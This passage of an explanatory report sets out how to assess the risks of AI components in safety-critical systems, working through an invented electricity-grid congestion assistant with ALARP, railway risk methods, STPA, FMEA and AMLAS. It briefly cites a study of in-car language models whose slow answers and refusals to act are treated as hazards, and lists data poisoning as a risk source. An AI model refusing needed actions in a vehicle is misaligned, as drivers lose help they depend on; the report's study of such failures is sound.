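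ALARP has a limited and disputed place in EU law. The European Commission once took Britain to court over a version of the principle in its workplace safety law, and the Court of Justice dismissed the case without deciding whether the principle was compatible with EU rules. Novelli and colleagues find that the AI Act's categories overlap with the ALARP bands, with high-risk systems in the middle one. The comparison is of limited use to a grid company because "high-risk" in the Act describes a class of products, while an ALARP band describes a particular risk in a particular installation. The Act's label determines which legal duties apply but does not establish whether the remaining risk is tolerable. Novelli and colleagues also criticise the Act for assigning risk by broad area of application rather than by real scenarios.

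European railway law offers three other ways to show that a risk is acceptable. They form part of the common safety method, which a company must apply to any significant change to the railway. An independent assessor reviews the work but may not dictate which of the three the company uses (European Commission, 2013).

The company can follow a code of practice, a written set of rules that controls the hazard when correctly applied. If the code is relevant and widely recognised in the railway sector, the risk needs no further analysis. This approach suits familiar equipment such as level-crossing barriers better than trained models, because few codes for trained models have a comparable record.

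The company can also compare the new system with a reference system. The reference must have proved acceptably safe in use and still qualify for approval today. Its functions, interfaces, operating conditions and environment must be similar to those of the new system. If the new system deviates from the reference, the company must show that it is at least as safe.

The obvious reference for the congestion assistant would be the same control room without it, but serious switching errors may be so rare that one control room's records cannot establish how often they happen. Railway law doesn't apply to grids, but the reasoning carries over. A company can safely use the previous version of a model as the reference for a retrained one only if it treats the retrained parameters as a deviation, even though the two versions have identical functions and surroundings. The regulation guards against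 a gradual build-up of changes. When a company judges whether a change is significant, it must take into account recent safety-related changes that it had considered insignificant.

If neither a code nor a reference system covers a hazard, the company must estimate the risk explicitly, in numbers, in words or in both. According to the regulation's preamble, companies often do this for complex or innovative changes, which describes most AI components. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1136* (2015) added numerical design targets for failures of technical functions:

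| Accident to which the failure could directly lead | Highest failure frequency per operating hour | Equivalent in continuous operation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophic: typically many people affected, multiple deaths | 10⁻⁹ | once in about 114,000 years |
| Critical: typically very few people affected, at least one death | 10⁻⁷ | once in about 1,140 years |

"Directly" means that no other failure has to occur first. If a train in a depot relied entirely on an AI obstacle detector, failure to detect a person could lead directly to a death, and the target of 10⁻⁷ would apply. If a remote driver also watches the track, the company may use a less demanding target, provided it can show that the driver keeps overall safety the same. The regulation calls such an outside safeguard a barrier.

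As under IEC 61508, numerical targets alone are not sufficient for software. Companies must also control systematic failures, which recur under the same conditions, through safety and quality processes that match the target. A trained model's errors are largely systematic, so a developer cannot rely on a low average error rate and also needs recognised development processes. These processes are much newer for trained models than for conventional signalling software. The targets also apply only to electrical, electronic and programmable systems, not to the railway as a whole.

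### Extending the railway method to trustworthiness

Ladj and Boussif (2025), in *Towards AI trustworthiness assessment framework for railway applications*, propose using the railway process for more than safety. They note that EN 50126, a European railway standard, already covers reliability, availability and maintainability by adapting its definition of risk to each. They would similarly widen "risk" to include harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

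The framework has four levels: the organisation, the railway application, the AI component and the model. For obstacle detection on a driverless train, analysts would first identify the risks of using the application on a real line. They would compare these with preset acceptance criteria, choose measures against any unacceptable risks, and pass the resulting requirements down to the object-recognition component and its neural network. A safety requirement at the top level might become robustness and explainability requirements at lower levels.

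Ladj and Boussif leave the hardest step, setting the acceptance criteria, outside the paper's scope, though they suggest that the railway principles might be adapted. The framework is therefore useful for deciding where in the process to judge tolerability, but not for deciding whether a risk is tolerable. They have also not yet validated it on real applications.

The existing method is also difficult to apply. Michiels and Spanhoff (2025), in *Preparatory steps towards a CSM Review*, a document of the EU Agency for Railways, acknowledge that the sector still struggles with risk-based standards after 20 years of legislation. They propose clarifying the regulation while keeping its risk assessment process. In June 2026 a committee of member states discussed a draft mandate for the revision. The draft calls for the agency to consider technical development and digitalisation, according to a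 Swedish account of the meeting, Transportstyrelsen's *Rapport från möte nr 109 i kommittén för driftskompatibilitet och säkerhet* (2026). Britain's rail regulator plans to update its guidance on the method so that companies treat AI risks like physical hazards, according to Railway News' *ORR Launches Safe AI Innovation Plan 2026 UK Railways*.

### The risk budget of the congestion assistant

A bad recommendation from the assistant can overload a line only if the power-flow check and the controller both miss it. A risk budget divides the tolerable risk among the assistant, the check and the controller. All the figures are invented.

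| Step | Rate | Number left per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recommendations | | 2,000 |
| Unsafe recommendations | 1 in 1,000 | 2 |
| Unsafe recommendations that the power-flow check misses | 5% | 0.1 |
| Those that the controller also misses | 10% | 0.01 |

The result is 0.01 unsafe actions carried out a year, or one every 100 years on average. The company sets this as its target, and each rate becomes a requirement. If controllers turn out to miss 20% of unsafe recommendations, the company can meet the target only if no more than one in 2,000 of the model's recommendations is unsafe.

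The company can reach 0.01 if the three rates hold, but that doesn't make 0.01 tolerable. A company that sets its target by multiplying its own estimates will always meet it, so the target needs a separate justification, such as a limit on how much the assistant may add to the overloads the grid already has. The figure also can't be compared directly with the railway targets. It works out at roughly one in a million per hour, about eleven times the railway limit for critical accidents, but it counts overloads, many of which may end without anyone losing power.

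Meeting the target would not be enough under ALARP. Suppose an overload costs society €2 million on average, and a second wind forecast from another supplier would halve the frequency of overloads from 0.01 to 0.005 a year. The benefit would be 0.005 × €2 million, or €10,000 a year. If the forecast costs €15,000 a year, it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but ALARP would probably require it because 1.5 times the benefit is hardly grossly disproportionate. A duplicate control-room team at €500,000 a year would cost 50 times the benefit, and the company could reasonably decline it.

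The multiplication also depends on assumptions about independence. It is exact if 5% is the check's miss rate for this model's unsafe recommendations and 10% is the controller's miss rate for those that have already passed the check. In practice, a company may measure each safeguard separately on ordinary test cases. It then assumes that the check is no more likely to miss the model's unsafe recommendations than those in the test cases, and that the controller is no more likely to miss the ones that pass the check.

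A wrong wind forecast breaks both assumptions, because the model, the check and the controller may all rely on it. Suppose wrong forecasts cause 0.4 of the 2 unsafe recommendations a year, and the check and the controller each miss half of these. Both then miss 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.1 a year. The other 1.6 add 0.008 at the original miss rates. The total of 0.108 is almost eleven times the target, even though the original miss rates still hold for four fifths of the unsafe recommendations.

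Workload can have a similar effect. A 10% miss rate measured on a quiet day will be too low for windy afternoons, when proposals cluster. Clustering alone doesn't change the expected number of unsafe recommendations, which stays at 2. The railway regulation requires that minor changes in assumptions not lead to significantly different requirements. By that standard, the company shouldn't rely on this budget until it has tested how often the safeguards fail together.

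### Whether the probabilities can be known in advance

One objection is that the budget looks more precise than it is, because nobody can know these rates before the assistant is in use. Zanotti and colleagues describe many AI systems as experimental technologies, whose risks are hard to estimate because people have little experience of operating them. They distinguish uncertainty that can be expressed in numbers, for instance as a range of probabilities, from severe uncertainty, where no meaningful probability is available. For a new AI system, even the list of possible failures may be incomplete.

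Their main examples are general-purpose systems such as large language models, which people can use for tasks the designers did not anticipate. They accept that estimates may be feasible for some systems, such as symbolic AI in controlled environments. The congestion assistant is a trained model, but it has one task on one grid, and engineers can test its proposals on thousands of past or simulated days before anyone relies on it. A language-model agent that answers any request from a control-room engineer would be much closer to the severe case.

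The company can use ranges where it has little evidence. Suppose it believes that between one in 2,000 and one in 250 recommendations are unsafe, that the check misses 2 to 10% of these, and that controllers miss 5 to 30% of those that get past the check. The most favourable combination gives 0.001 unsafe actions a year and the least favourable 0.24, or about one every four years. The target lies between these figures, so the company has not shown that it meets the target. The ranges still show where more evidence would help most. The model's rate of unsafe recommendations has the widest range, a factor of eight, and is probably also the easiest to narrow by testing.

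Ranges don't help with a failure that nobody has thought of. For such cases, Zanotti and colleagues recommend limiting where a system is used, starting with few users and monitoring it continuously. They acknowledge that some risks appear only at scale. For example, a trial in one region might go well, but several regions using the same model could shift power onto the same connecting line at once. Because of this objection, 0.01 shouldn't be treated as a prediction, but it is still useful as a requirement because it gives the company something definite to test before deployment and check afterwards.

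### Harms that do not fit a safety scale

Another objection is that some harms can't be expressed as a number of events per year. Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights*, distinguish material harms, such as injury and financial loss, from immaterial ones, such as damage to privacy, equality or dignity. They add that different groups often see the same AI risk differently. Widening the definition of risk, as Ladj and Boussif propose, includes these harms but doesn't provide a unit for measuring them.

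The scale covers only part of the harm from loss of skill. If controllers who rarely plan switching themselves become worse at spotting bad proposals, their miss rate might rise from 10% to 20% over several years. The expected number of unsafe actions would double to 0.02 a year. The company can include this effect in the budget if it treats the miss rate as variable. The budget does not cover the controllers' loss of professional independence, which they may regard as a harm even if no line is ever overloaded.

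Unfairness fits less well. Suppose the assistant often relieves congestion by leaving the same rural district connected through a single line. Every proposal passes the overload check, but the district has more power cuts than its neighbours. The company can count the cuts, but that is not enough to decide whether the difference is unfair, because a second line to a thinly populated district costs far more per customer.

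Ferrigno and colleagues suggest a qualitative method for such questions. Analysts describe specific situations in which the system would be used, identify the legal duties and rights each one affects, and decide which should take priority when they conflict. Article 27 of the AI Act requires some deployers to carry out a related fundamental rights impact assessment but exempts high-risk systems used in critical infrastructure, so the assessment would be voluntary for a grid company.

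Novelli and colleagues propose a proportionality test that weighs the values an AI system affects against the burden that risk controls place on those same values. In the rural example, a rule that shared the risk of power cuts more evenly would sometimes exclude the switching action with the largest safety margin. Under the test, the grid company would have to compare how seriously each option affects the people concerned. Any scores the company used would be judgements, and the district's residents might score the options differently.

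The company should therefore set a separate limit for fairness and involve the affected customers in setting it. If it converted unfairness into an equivalent number of overloads, overloading fewer lines could offset treating one district badly.

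## Hazard analysis of a system that contains a trained model

The congestion assistant's risk budget covers one kind of event, an overload that follows an unsafe recommendation. In hazard analysis, engineers look for events that are not yet in the budget. The analysis can also show whether the safeguards in the budget are likely to fail together. Engineers have established methods for hazard analysis, but they developed several of them for equipment that wears out and breaks, and a trained model can give harmful advice when nothing is broken.

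### Four methods

| Method | Starting point | Question the team asks | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) | Each component or function | How could this fail, and what would follow? | A ranked list of failures |
| Fault tree analysis | One unwanted event | Which combinations of causes could produce it? | A tree of causes, often with a probability |
| Hazard and operability study (HAZOP) | The intended working of each part of a process | What if it deviates from the intention? | A worksheet of deviations, causes, consequences and safeguards |
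| System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) | Losses that must not happen | Which commands or decisions would be unsafe, and when? | Unsafe control actions and the requirements that prevent them |

*Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) sets out a common version of FMEA step by step. The team scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiplies the three scores into a risk priority number. To use invented scores, if the assistant's power-flow program stops responding, that failure might score 3, 4 and 1, which gives 12. A wrong line limit in the program's database might score 8, 2 and 9, which gives 144. Its detection score is high because nobody would notice the error until a line overheated. The numbers help a team decide what to fix first, but they have no unit, so the second failure is not twelve times as dangerous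 as the first.

A fault tree works backwards from an unwanted event to its causes. Engineers join the causes with AND gates, where all of them must occur, and OR gates, where one is enough. The tree helps to identify minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that produce the event (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025, *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*). For an overload caused by the assistant, one such set has three members: the model makes an unsafe proposal, the check misses it and the controller accepts it. The risk budget is the calculation for the AND gate that joins these three failures. An event tree works forwards from a first event to its possible outcomes.

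HAZOP comes from the chemical industry. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, it spread there after the Flixborough disaster, which killed 28 people. A team from several disciplines goes through a full description of the process and questions every part of it, usually with guide words such as "no", "more", "reverse" and "late". In a chemical plant, the team applies these words to things like the flow in a pipe. For the assistant, the team would use them to ask about a missing proposal, a late one, or one that involves more switching than necessary.

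STPA rests on an accident model by the engineer Nancy Leveson. According to this model, as summarised in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026), most accidents in complex, software-intensive systems begin with unsafe interactions between components that each work as designed. Analysts therefore draw the system as a set of control loops, in which commands go out and information about their effects comes back. They then consider four ways each command could be unsafe: it is missing when the system needs it, it is given when it does harm, it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or it stops too soon or continues too long.

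### Harm without a broken part

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) argues that FMEA and fault trees are unsuitable for AI-based systems because they assume that parts fail at random. A trained model's errors, like those of other software, are mostly systematic. Khlaaf adds that safety engineering must address harm from systems that meet their specifications as well as from those that don't.

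Suppose the assistant's developer trained it to relieve overloaded lines with as little switching as possible, and it passed its tests. On a day unlike any in the training data, it proposes opening a coupler, which would overload a neighbouring line. The computers work, the code does what the programmers intended, and the model's parameters are the ones the developer approved, so an FMEA limited to broken parts would not include this event.

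Khlaaf's objection is strongest against an FMEA of physical parts, or a probability calculated from their failure rates. A team can also use an FMEA to list failures of functions. Rismani and colleagues did so for an image-generating system, and one failure mode they listed was that a filter for non-English text, though not broken, also removed new English words used by particular social groups. A fault tree can likewise include "the model makes an unsafe proposal" as a basic cause. The tree does not show why the model does this, and the team has to get the probability from tests.

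HAZOP also covers hazards that arise without a broken part, but it needs a description of the intended behaviour, which is incomplete for a trained model. A team can ask what happens if a proposal arrives late, but it can't check every proposal against a written statement of the right one.

STPA is the least affected, since the team judges each command by whether it could lead to a hazard, whatever the specification says. But it gives no likelihoods, so the grid company still needs a fault tree or a risk budget to find out whether it meets its target.

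### STPA applied to the congestion assistant

The details and figures of this analysis are invented. The team begins with the *losses*, which are death or injury, customers without power, and damaged equipment. Next it names the *hazards*, the states of the system that could lead to a loss:

- H1: a line carries more power than its limit, or would do so after the loss of one component.
- H2: a line is live while a repair crew is working on it.

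The definition of an unsafe recommendation counts only overloads, so it excludes H2. The power-flow check would pass a proposal to reconnect the crew's line if the resulting loadings were acceptable. Grid companies isolate and earth lines before work starts, a conventional safeguard that should prevent the injury. However, the developer would not have learned from the risk budget that the assistant relies on this safeguard.

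The team then draws the *control structure*, shown here as a table. In the STPA literature, a "controller" is anything that issues commands, including software, but in the table it means only the person in the control room.

| Part of the system | Control actions | Information used |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assistant | Propose a switching action | Grid data, forecasts |
| Power-flow check | Pass a proposal; block it | The proposal, grid data, forecasts |
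| Controller | Accept a proposal; reject it | The proposal, control-room screens, calls from substation staff |
| Developer | Choose training data; release a model version | Error reports from the grid company |

The developer belongs in the control structure because a poor choice of training data can make advice unsafe years later. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea in DeepSTPA, an extension of STPA that adds control loops for data and training. DeepSTPA also models the functions of individual network layers to find root causes. The paper compares it with ordinary STPA on an automatic emergency braking system. A grid company could add the extra loops fairly easily, but a company that buys its model may not have enough access to examine the layers.

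From the control structure the team derives *unsafe control actions*, *causal scenarios* that explain how each could arise, and *safety requirements*. Five examples follow.

| Type | Unsafe control action | Causal scenario | Safety requirement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missing | The assistant proposes nothing while a line is overloaded (H1) | The model finds no solution, and controllers take its silence to mean that all is well | A separate alarm must report every overload within 10 seconds, even with the assistant off |
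| Harmful | The check passes a proposal that would overload another line (H1) | The grid data show an open coupler as closed | The check must use an independent data source and block the proposal if the sources disagree |
| Harmful | The assistant proposes reconnecting a line that a crew is repairing (H2) | The maintenance register is not among its inputs | The check must block any action on a line in the maintenance register |
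| Too late | The controller accepts a proposal that was correct 20 minutes earlier (H1) | Proposals queue up while power flows change | The check must recalculate on acceptance, with data at most one minute old |
| Too long | The controller leaves a coupler open after the congestion has ended (H1) | The assistant reacts only to overloads and never proposes closing the coupler | Each opening must have an end time, at which the screen prompts a review |

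In the late acceptance, nothing fails. The assistant makes its proposal at 17:00, and the check correctly passes it. By 17:20, when the controller reaches it in the queue, the wind has picked up and the same switching would overload another line. A test that compares each proposal with the state of the grid when it was made would count this one as safe, so the budget's rate of one unsafe recommendation in 1,000 does not include proposals that become unsafe while they wait in the queue.

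Average delay is a poor measure of this danger. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) tested language models in cars and found that some configurations had tolerable average response times, but their slowest answers were still an obstacle to safe use. It treats such delays, and refusals to act, as relevant to hazards. Its sample of 30 can show that the problem exists but not how common it is. For the assistant, a limit on the age of the data at acceptance is safer than a limit on average delay.

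### One data source behind two safeguards

The control structure lists grid data in the rows for both the assistant and the check. Suppose a faulty position sensor reports a coupler as closed when it is open. The model proposes a switching action that would be safe with the coupler closed. Both programs work correctly but use the wrong coupler position, so the check calculates the loadings with the coupler closed, finds no overload and passes the proposal.

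This adds a two-member cut set to the fault tree: wrong grid data that lead to an unsafe proposal, and a controller who accepts it. The check no longer counts as a safeguard in these cases. Suppose wrong data cause 20% of the 2 unsafe recommendations a year, and the check passes all the recommendations they cause. These figures, like the rest of the example, are invented.

| Per year | Shared data | Independent data for the check |
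| --- | --- | --- |
| Unsafe recommendations caused by wrong data | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Of these, number that pass the check | 0.4 | 0.02 |
| Other unsafe recommendations | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Of these, number that pass the check | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Total that pass the check | 0.48 | 0.1 |
| Number that the controller also misses (10%) | 0.048 | 0.01 |

With shared data, the company should expect 0.048 unsafe actions a year, or about one every 21 years. That is almost five times the target of 0.01. An independent data source for the check brings the rate back within the target, provided the check again misses only 5% of these recommendations. The calculation also keeps the controller's miss rate at 10%, which is optimistic if the control-room screens show the same wrong coupler position. If controllers accepted every such proposal, shared data would cause 0.408 unsafe actions a year.

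A second database doesn't help if the same sensor feeds both. A better design might compare the calculated loadings with currents measured on the lines. Even then, some errors could affect both sources. If one in ten did, 0.138 unsafe recommendations would pass the check and 0.0138 would also pass the controller, which is 38% over the target. The requirement should therefore state what the two sources must not share, including sensors, communication links and the software that cleans the data. Independent sources may also disagree, and if they do so on 2% of proposals, controllers will have to plan about 40 switching actions a year without the assistant.

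Engineers who use fault trees routinely look for common causes, and a careful engineer would probably have found this problem too. STPA makes the problem harder to overlook because the team has to write down what information each part uses before considering what could go wrong.

### Lists of AI risk sources

A team can list only the causal scenarios it thinks of, and grid engineers may know little about how trained models fail. Lists of AI-specific risk sources can fill some of the gaps. Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026), in *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, derived such a list from the EU AI Act. They divided Articles 9 to 15, which set out the rules for high-risk systems, into 87 requirements, and four raters classified them. Only 27 (31%) directly address a source of risk specific to AI. Another 40 prescribe processes, and the remaining 20 documentation.

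The resulting list has 40 risk sources in three groups. Seventeen concern data and its governance, such as unrepresentative data or wrong labels. Thirteen concern the interaction between people and AI, including automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The other ten are technical and include data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data. Without such a list, a grid engineer who asks why the assistant might propose a harmful action may well overlook poisoning.

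Schnitzer and colleagues describe the list as a minimum. They find that the Act's explicit requirements don't address distribution shift, emergent behaviour or explainability, although the list partly covers explainability by including output that lacks interpretability. Distribution shift, a change in the conditions a model meets compared with its training data, is a serious omission for a grid that keeps adding solar parks. The omission doesn't excuse developers from considering it, because Article 9 requires providers to identify all known and foreseeable risks. The classification is also uncertain. The raters agreed least on which requirements concern AI risks, and all four were AI specialists from the same institution, so lawyers or grid engineers might have classified the requirements differently.

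The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence (TAID)* (2025) lists risks by life-cycle stage and gives the possible damage, metrics and mitigations for each. It is about military systems, but two of the risks, data drift and the loss of human skills, apply equally to a power grid's control room.

Neither list would be likely to lead a team to the shared data source. "Erroneous data" in the AI Act list comes from Article 10, which concerns data for training, validation and testing, but the wrong coupler position is live operating data. A team could check every training record, tick off the entry and leave the problem in place. A longer list would not solve this, because the connection between the two programs is specific to one installation. Khlaaf makes a related criticism of collections of AI harms, which don't show how a harm applies to a specific system or how likely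 it is. It makes sense to draw the control structure first and then check the list for further causes of each unsafe control action.

### Comparing the methods on AI systems

According to *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025), developers of products with machine learning seldom use FMEA or STPA. Evidence on how the two methods compare is therefore thin. In one of the more direct comparisons, Rismani and colleagues applied both to a text-to-image system at three stages: preparing the training data, combining the model with other software, and use by artists. They drew on workshops with 15 artists and interviews with 8 industry experts. The lead author spent 10 to 12 hours on each analysis.

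FMEA produced 22 failure modes for the training data and 14 for the combined product, while STPA produced 22 and 16 unsafe control actions. The findings differed more in content than in number. Both methods found filters that removed too much or too little, but STPA also covered interactions between teams. In one of its unsafe control actions, the team responsible for ethical requirements delivered them too late for the product team to build the filters. Something similar could happen if a grid company told its developer about a new solar park only after the model had been retrained.

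The counts don't show which method finds more, partly because Rismani and colleagues didn't complete the analyses. For the training data, for instance, they examined four of the six control actions. The same person led both analyses, so ideas from one could have carried over to the other. None of the team had ten years' experience in safety engineering, and the system they studied, an image generator, is very different from a control room. The study gives a grid company a reason to use STPA for problems between people and organisations, but it doesn't justify dropping FMEA for the hardware.

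### Language models that draft hazard analyses

Hazard analysis takes a lot of expert time, and engineers have tried to hand some of the work to language models. In an early experiment, an analyst discussed possible causes of hazards with a model (Diemert and Weber, 2023, *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*). *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) reports that 64% of the responses contained useful information. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used ChatGPT for STPA on emergency braking and electricity demand management. They judged it inadequate without human intervention but thought it might outperform experts if people designed the collaboration carefully.

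Later results depend heavily on what the researchers measured. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, gave four models, including GPT-4o, the same chemical plant diagram and prompt. All four models' worksheets scored above 86% for similarity to an expert's, but only 19 to 37% of their scenarios were valid, and most of the safeguards they suggested were procedures. The models were already old when the article appeared.

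*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that language models completed STPA tasks with high accuracy when tested against analyses that engineers had built. Filling in part of an existing analysis is probably easier than producing a whole one. In *Large language models powered system safety assessment* (Kaya, Bovell and colleagues, 2025), ChatGPT and Gemini carried out STPA alone, and both failed to apply systems thinking or to follow up on their own earlier output. This is a serious weakness because each step of STPA builds on the previous one.

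The largest and most recent of these tests, *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), uses 3,000 hazard cases from industrial car projects, all involving unintended drive force. Nine models, including GPT-5.5, had to describe each hazard and then rate how severe it is, how often the situation arises and how well the driver could control it. These ratings determine the safety integrity level that car makers assign.

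The models identified the people at risk almost perfectly. They were much worse at reconstructing the chain of events, where the best score was 0.200 out of 1. For the integrity level, the best score was 0.261 out of 1 on a measure that weights rare and common levels equally. A few simple hand-written rules scored 0.171, beating 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. Newer models may do better, but a team would need to test them on its own kind of system before relying on their ratings.

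Most notably, the models left out details that affect the danger, such as a downhill road, and misjudged how well a driver could avoid the accident. In one case, a car was already slowing down with a vulnerable road user 33 metres ahead, and the model rated the situation as far harder to control than the experts had. That mistake was on the cautious side, but many others were not. With ordinary prompts, the models assigned no integrity level to 14.9% of the cases that needed one. When the prompt told them to write out their reasoning first, the share rose to 41.0%. The review *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering (2025)* likewise found that language models make it faster to write an FMEA but score severity, occurrence and detection inconsistently.

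Tetteh and colleagues applied STPA to the drafting tool itself. They describe tools that cite nonexistent standards, write requirements too vague to test, and keep no record linking a prompt to the resulting text. From their analysis they derived 21 principles for the tool's output and 8 for the system around it. On 20 adversarial test cases, instructions based on the 21 output principles raised the average safety score by 79%, while a general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest did not improve it. They say the field had overlooked the analysis of the tool, although *Exploring the Impact of Large Language Models on Safety-Critical Processes* (2025) had already applied STPA to the interaction between engineers and language models.

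Even a good AI draft can narrow what reviewers look for. Siddique argues that engineers who start from one spend most of their effort, 60 to 70% by his estimate, checking what it contains and have little left for what it omits. His argument rests on a theoretical model and research on automation in other fields, not on measurements of safety teams. However, the precaution he recommends takes little extra effort. Engineers do their own analysis first and only then ask the AI to look for gaps. For the congestion assistant, they would draw the control structure themselves. If an AI drew it and left out the column on information, reviewers might correct the wording of every unsafe control action and never notice the shared grid data.

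### Whether an analysis can be complete

No team can prove before deployment that it has found every hazard. Siddique calls this one of the basic limits of safety engineering and adds that five experienced engineers would build five different fault trees for the same system. The problem is worse for a trained model because nobody can check how it responds to every possible state of the grid.

Reviewers can still check part of the work for completeness. The tool built by Tetteh and colleagues creates a slot for every combination of a control action and one of the four types of unsafe action, and the model must fill it or explain why it doesn't apply. The congestion assistant's control structure has seven control actions and therefore 28 slots, and the examples above fill five of them. A reviewer can easily see whether any slots are blank, but not whether the control structure is right. If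 the team forgot that a neighbouring grid company also switches lines near the border, the model could fill all 28 slots and the analysis would still omit that switching.

Comparing the findings of two independent teams gives a rough estimate of how many causal scenarios both have missed, using a method that ecologists developed for counting animals. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one team finds 30 scenarios and another finds 24, with 18 in common. The second team found 18 of the first team's 30, or 60%. If it found 60% of all scenarios, there are 24 / 0.6 = 40 in total. Together the teams found 36, so about four remain. The estimate assumes that the teams' findings are independent and that all scenarios are equally easy to find. Engineers with the same training tend to miss the same things, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. This problem would be severe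 if both teams started from the same AI draft.

The grid company therefore shouldn't claim that it has identified all hazards, and a regulator shouldn't accept such a claim. The company can defend the narrower claim that named people examined every control action in a stated version of the system, under stated conditions, and recorded their reasons for each slot they left empty. When an incident reveals a scenario they missed, engineers can use the record to find out whether the control structure was wrong or someone dismissed the scenario for a bad reason.

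## Operating conditions and evidence that a model meets its requirements

The risk budget allows the congestion assistant one unsafe recommendation in 1,000. Whether the model meets this limit depends on which days the developer tests it on. It might make one unsafe recommendation in 5,000 on ordinary weekdays and one in 50 during storms. The developer and the grid company must therefore first agree on the conditions in which the limit applies.

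### The operating domain

The operating domain is the stated set of conditions under which an AI component should work and for which the evidence that it meets its requirements holds. Car makers and aviation authorities call it the operational design domain. It differs from the intended purpose, which is the task the component is meant to do, and from the training distribution, which is the mix of situations in the training data.

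The assistant's purpose is to recommend switching actions that relieve overloaded lines. An engineer who used it to decide where to build new lines would be using it outside that purpose, even if conditions were well within the operating domain. The AI Act does not clearly separate purpose from operating conditions, because its definition of intended purpose includes the context and conditions of use that the provider specifies. A separate list of conditions is still useful because testers need to know which situations to sample.

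Khlaaf proposes operating domains for AI systems in general, and argues that general-purpose models have too many possible uses for anyone to assess their risks properly without a defined domain. For RTE's language-model agents, the domain would have to state which kinds of request the tests cover.

A domain for the congestion assistant might look like this. All its figures are invented.

| Condition | Inside the operating domain |
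| --- | --- |
| Season | All year, except days with an ice warning |
| Network layout | The region's 40 substations as connected on 1 January, with up to two lines out of service |
| Load | 600 to 1,800 MW |
| Missing sensors | Up to 4 of 400 line measurements |

A Sunday in May with a load of 640 MW, two lines out for maintenance and one measurement missing is within every limit, but none of the 20,000 situations in the training data had both a load below 700 MW and two lines out. A reviewer who checks each condition separately would miss this gap, because 1,000 situations had the low load and 800 had two lines out. In the years the data cover, planners scheduled double outages for weekdays, when demand is high, but they have since moved them to Sundays. The combination now occurs regularly, and although the model may still give good advice when it does, nobody has evidence of this.

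The limit on missing sensors covers only measurements that the software detects as missing, so if a sensor reports an open coupler as closed, the assistant is still within its stated domain. The company could add "all coupler positions are correct" to the list, but someone would have to check that assumption in operation.

A narrow domain is easier to test but leaves controllers without help more often. If the company excluded all double outages, it would avoid the Sunday problem but lose the assistant on some of the most congested days.

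### AMLAS, from safety requirement to deployed model

Once the operating conditions are settled, the developer needs a procedure for producing the evidence. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), from the University of York, sets out a widely cited procedure with six stages. Each stage ends with a written argument, and together these arguments form the safety case for the component.

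| Stage | What it passes on | For the congestion assistant (invented) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Scoping | Safety requirements allocated to the AI component | At most 1 in 1,000 recommendations is unsafe |
| 2. Requirements | Measurable requirements for the model, and the results of validating them | The limit must also hold with four measurements missing |
| 3. Data | Development data, internal test data, verification data and a log of how the team made them | 20,000 training situations and two separate test sets |
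| 4. Learning | The chosen model, internal test results and a log of design decisions | One model selected from several candidates |
| 5. Verification | Test results or proofs from people independent of the developers | Results on situations the developers have never seen |
| 6. Deployment | Integration test results and a log of expected errors | Errors that the power-flow check and the controller must catch |

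In the first stage, engineers decide how much of the system's safety depends on the AI component, taking into account other safeguards, including people. The assistant's limit of 1 in 1,000 is acceptable only because the check and the controller come after it. AMLAS assumes that the system's safety requirements are correct and records that assumption, so it does not make up for a hazard that the earlier analysis missed.

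The second stage turns a requirement about the world into one about the model's output. Hawkins and colleagues use the example of a car that must identify pedestrians at a crossing. Part of this requirement becomes a rule that the box the model draws around a pedestrian may be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that fits. The model's requirements must always cover performance and robustness, meaning performance on inputs similar but not identical to the training data. Experts then review the requirements, or engineers simulate a system that obeys them, to check whether meeting them would make the system safe.

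Third, the data must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Hawkins and colleagues cite a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure, for which 93.6% of the training data came from men. Completeness is difficult because the number of possible combinations grows quickly. A detector for 43 classes of road sign, with seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction, already has 16,856 combinations to cover. Under the guidance, teams should therefore look systematically for gaps and justify those that remain. The guidance also warns that a rare combination of difficult conditions can be inside the operating domain but absent from the development data, as on the Sunday in May, and recommends including such cases in the verification data.

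In the learning stage, the developers train candidate models, test them on the internal test data and choose one. If no candidate meets the requirements, they return to the data or the requirements. Other people then verify the chosen model on data the developers must not see, because a developer can always train a model to get a particular example right without fixing the weakness it revealed. Every safety requirement needs at least one test or proof.

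During deployment, the team installs the model on its real hardware and connects it to the rest of the system. The team lists the errors it expects, shows that the system stays safe when they occur, and arranges to monitor the assumptions behind the evidence. It can also run the model in shadow mode, where the model receives live data while people continue to rely on an existing system.

The guidance concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples and does not change once in use. If the assistant had learned by trial and error in a grid simulator, the advice on requirements and data would still help, but the stages on learning and verification would need additions.

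### The W-shaped process and the state of the rules

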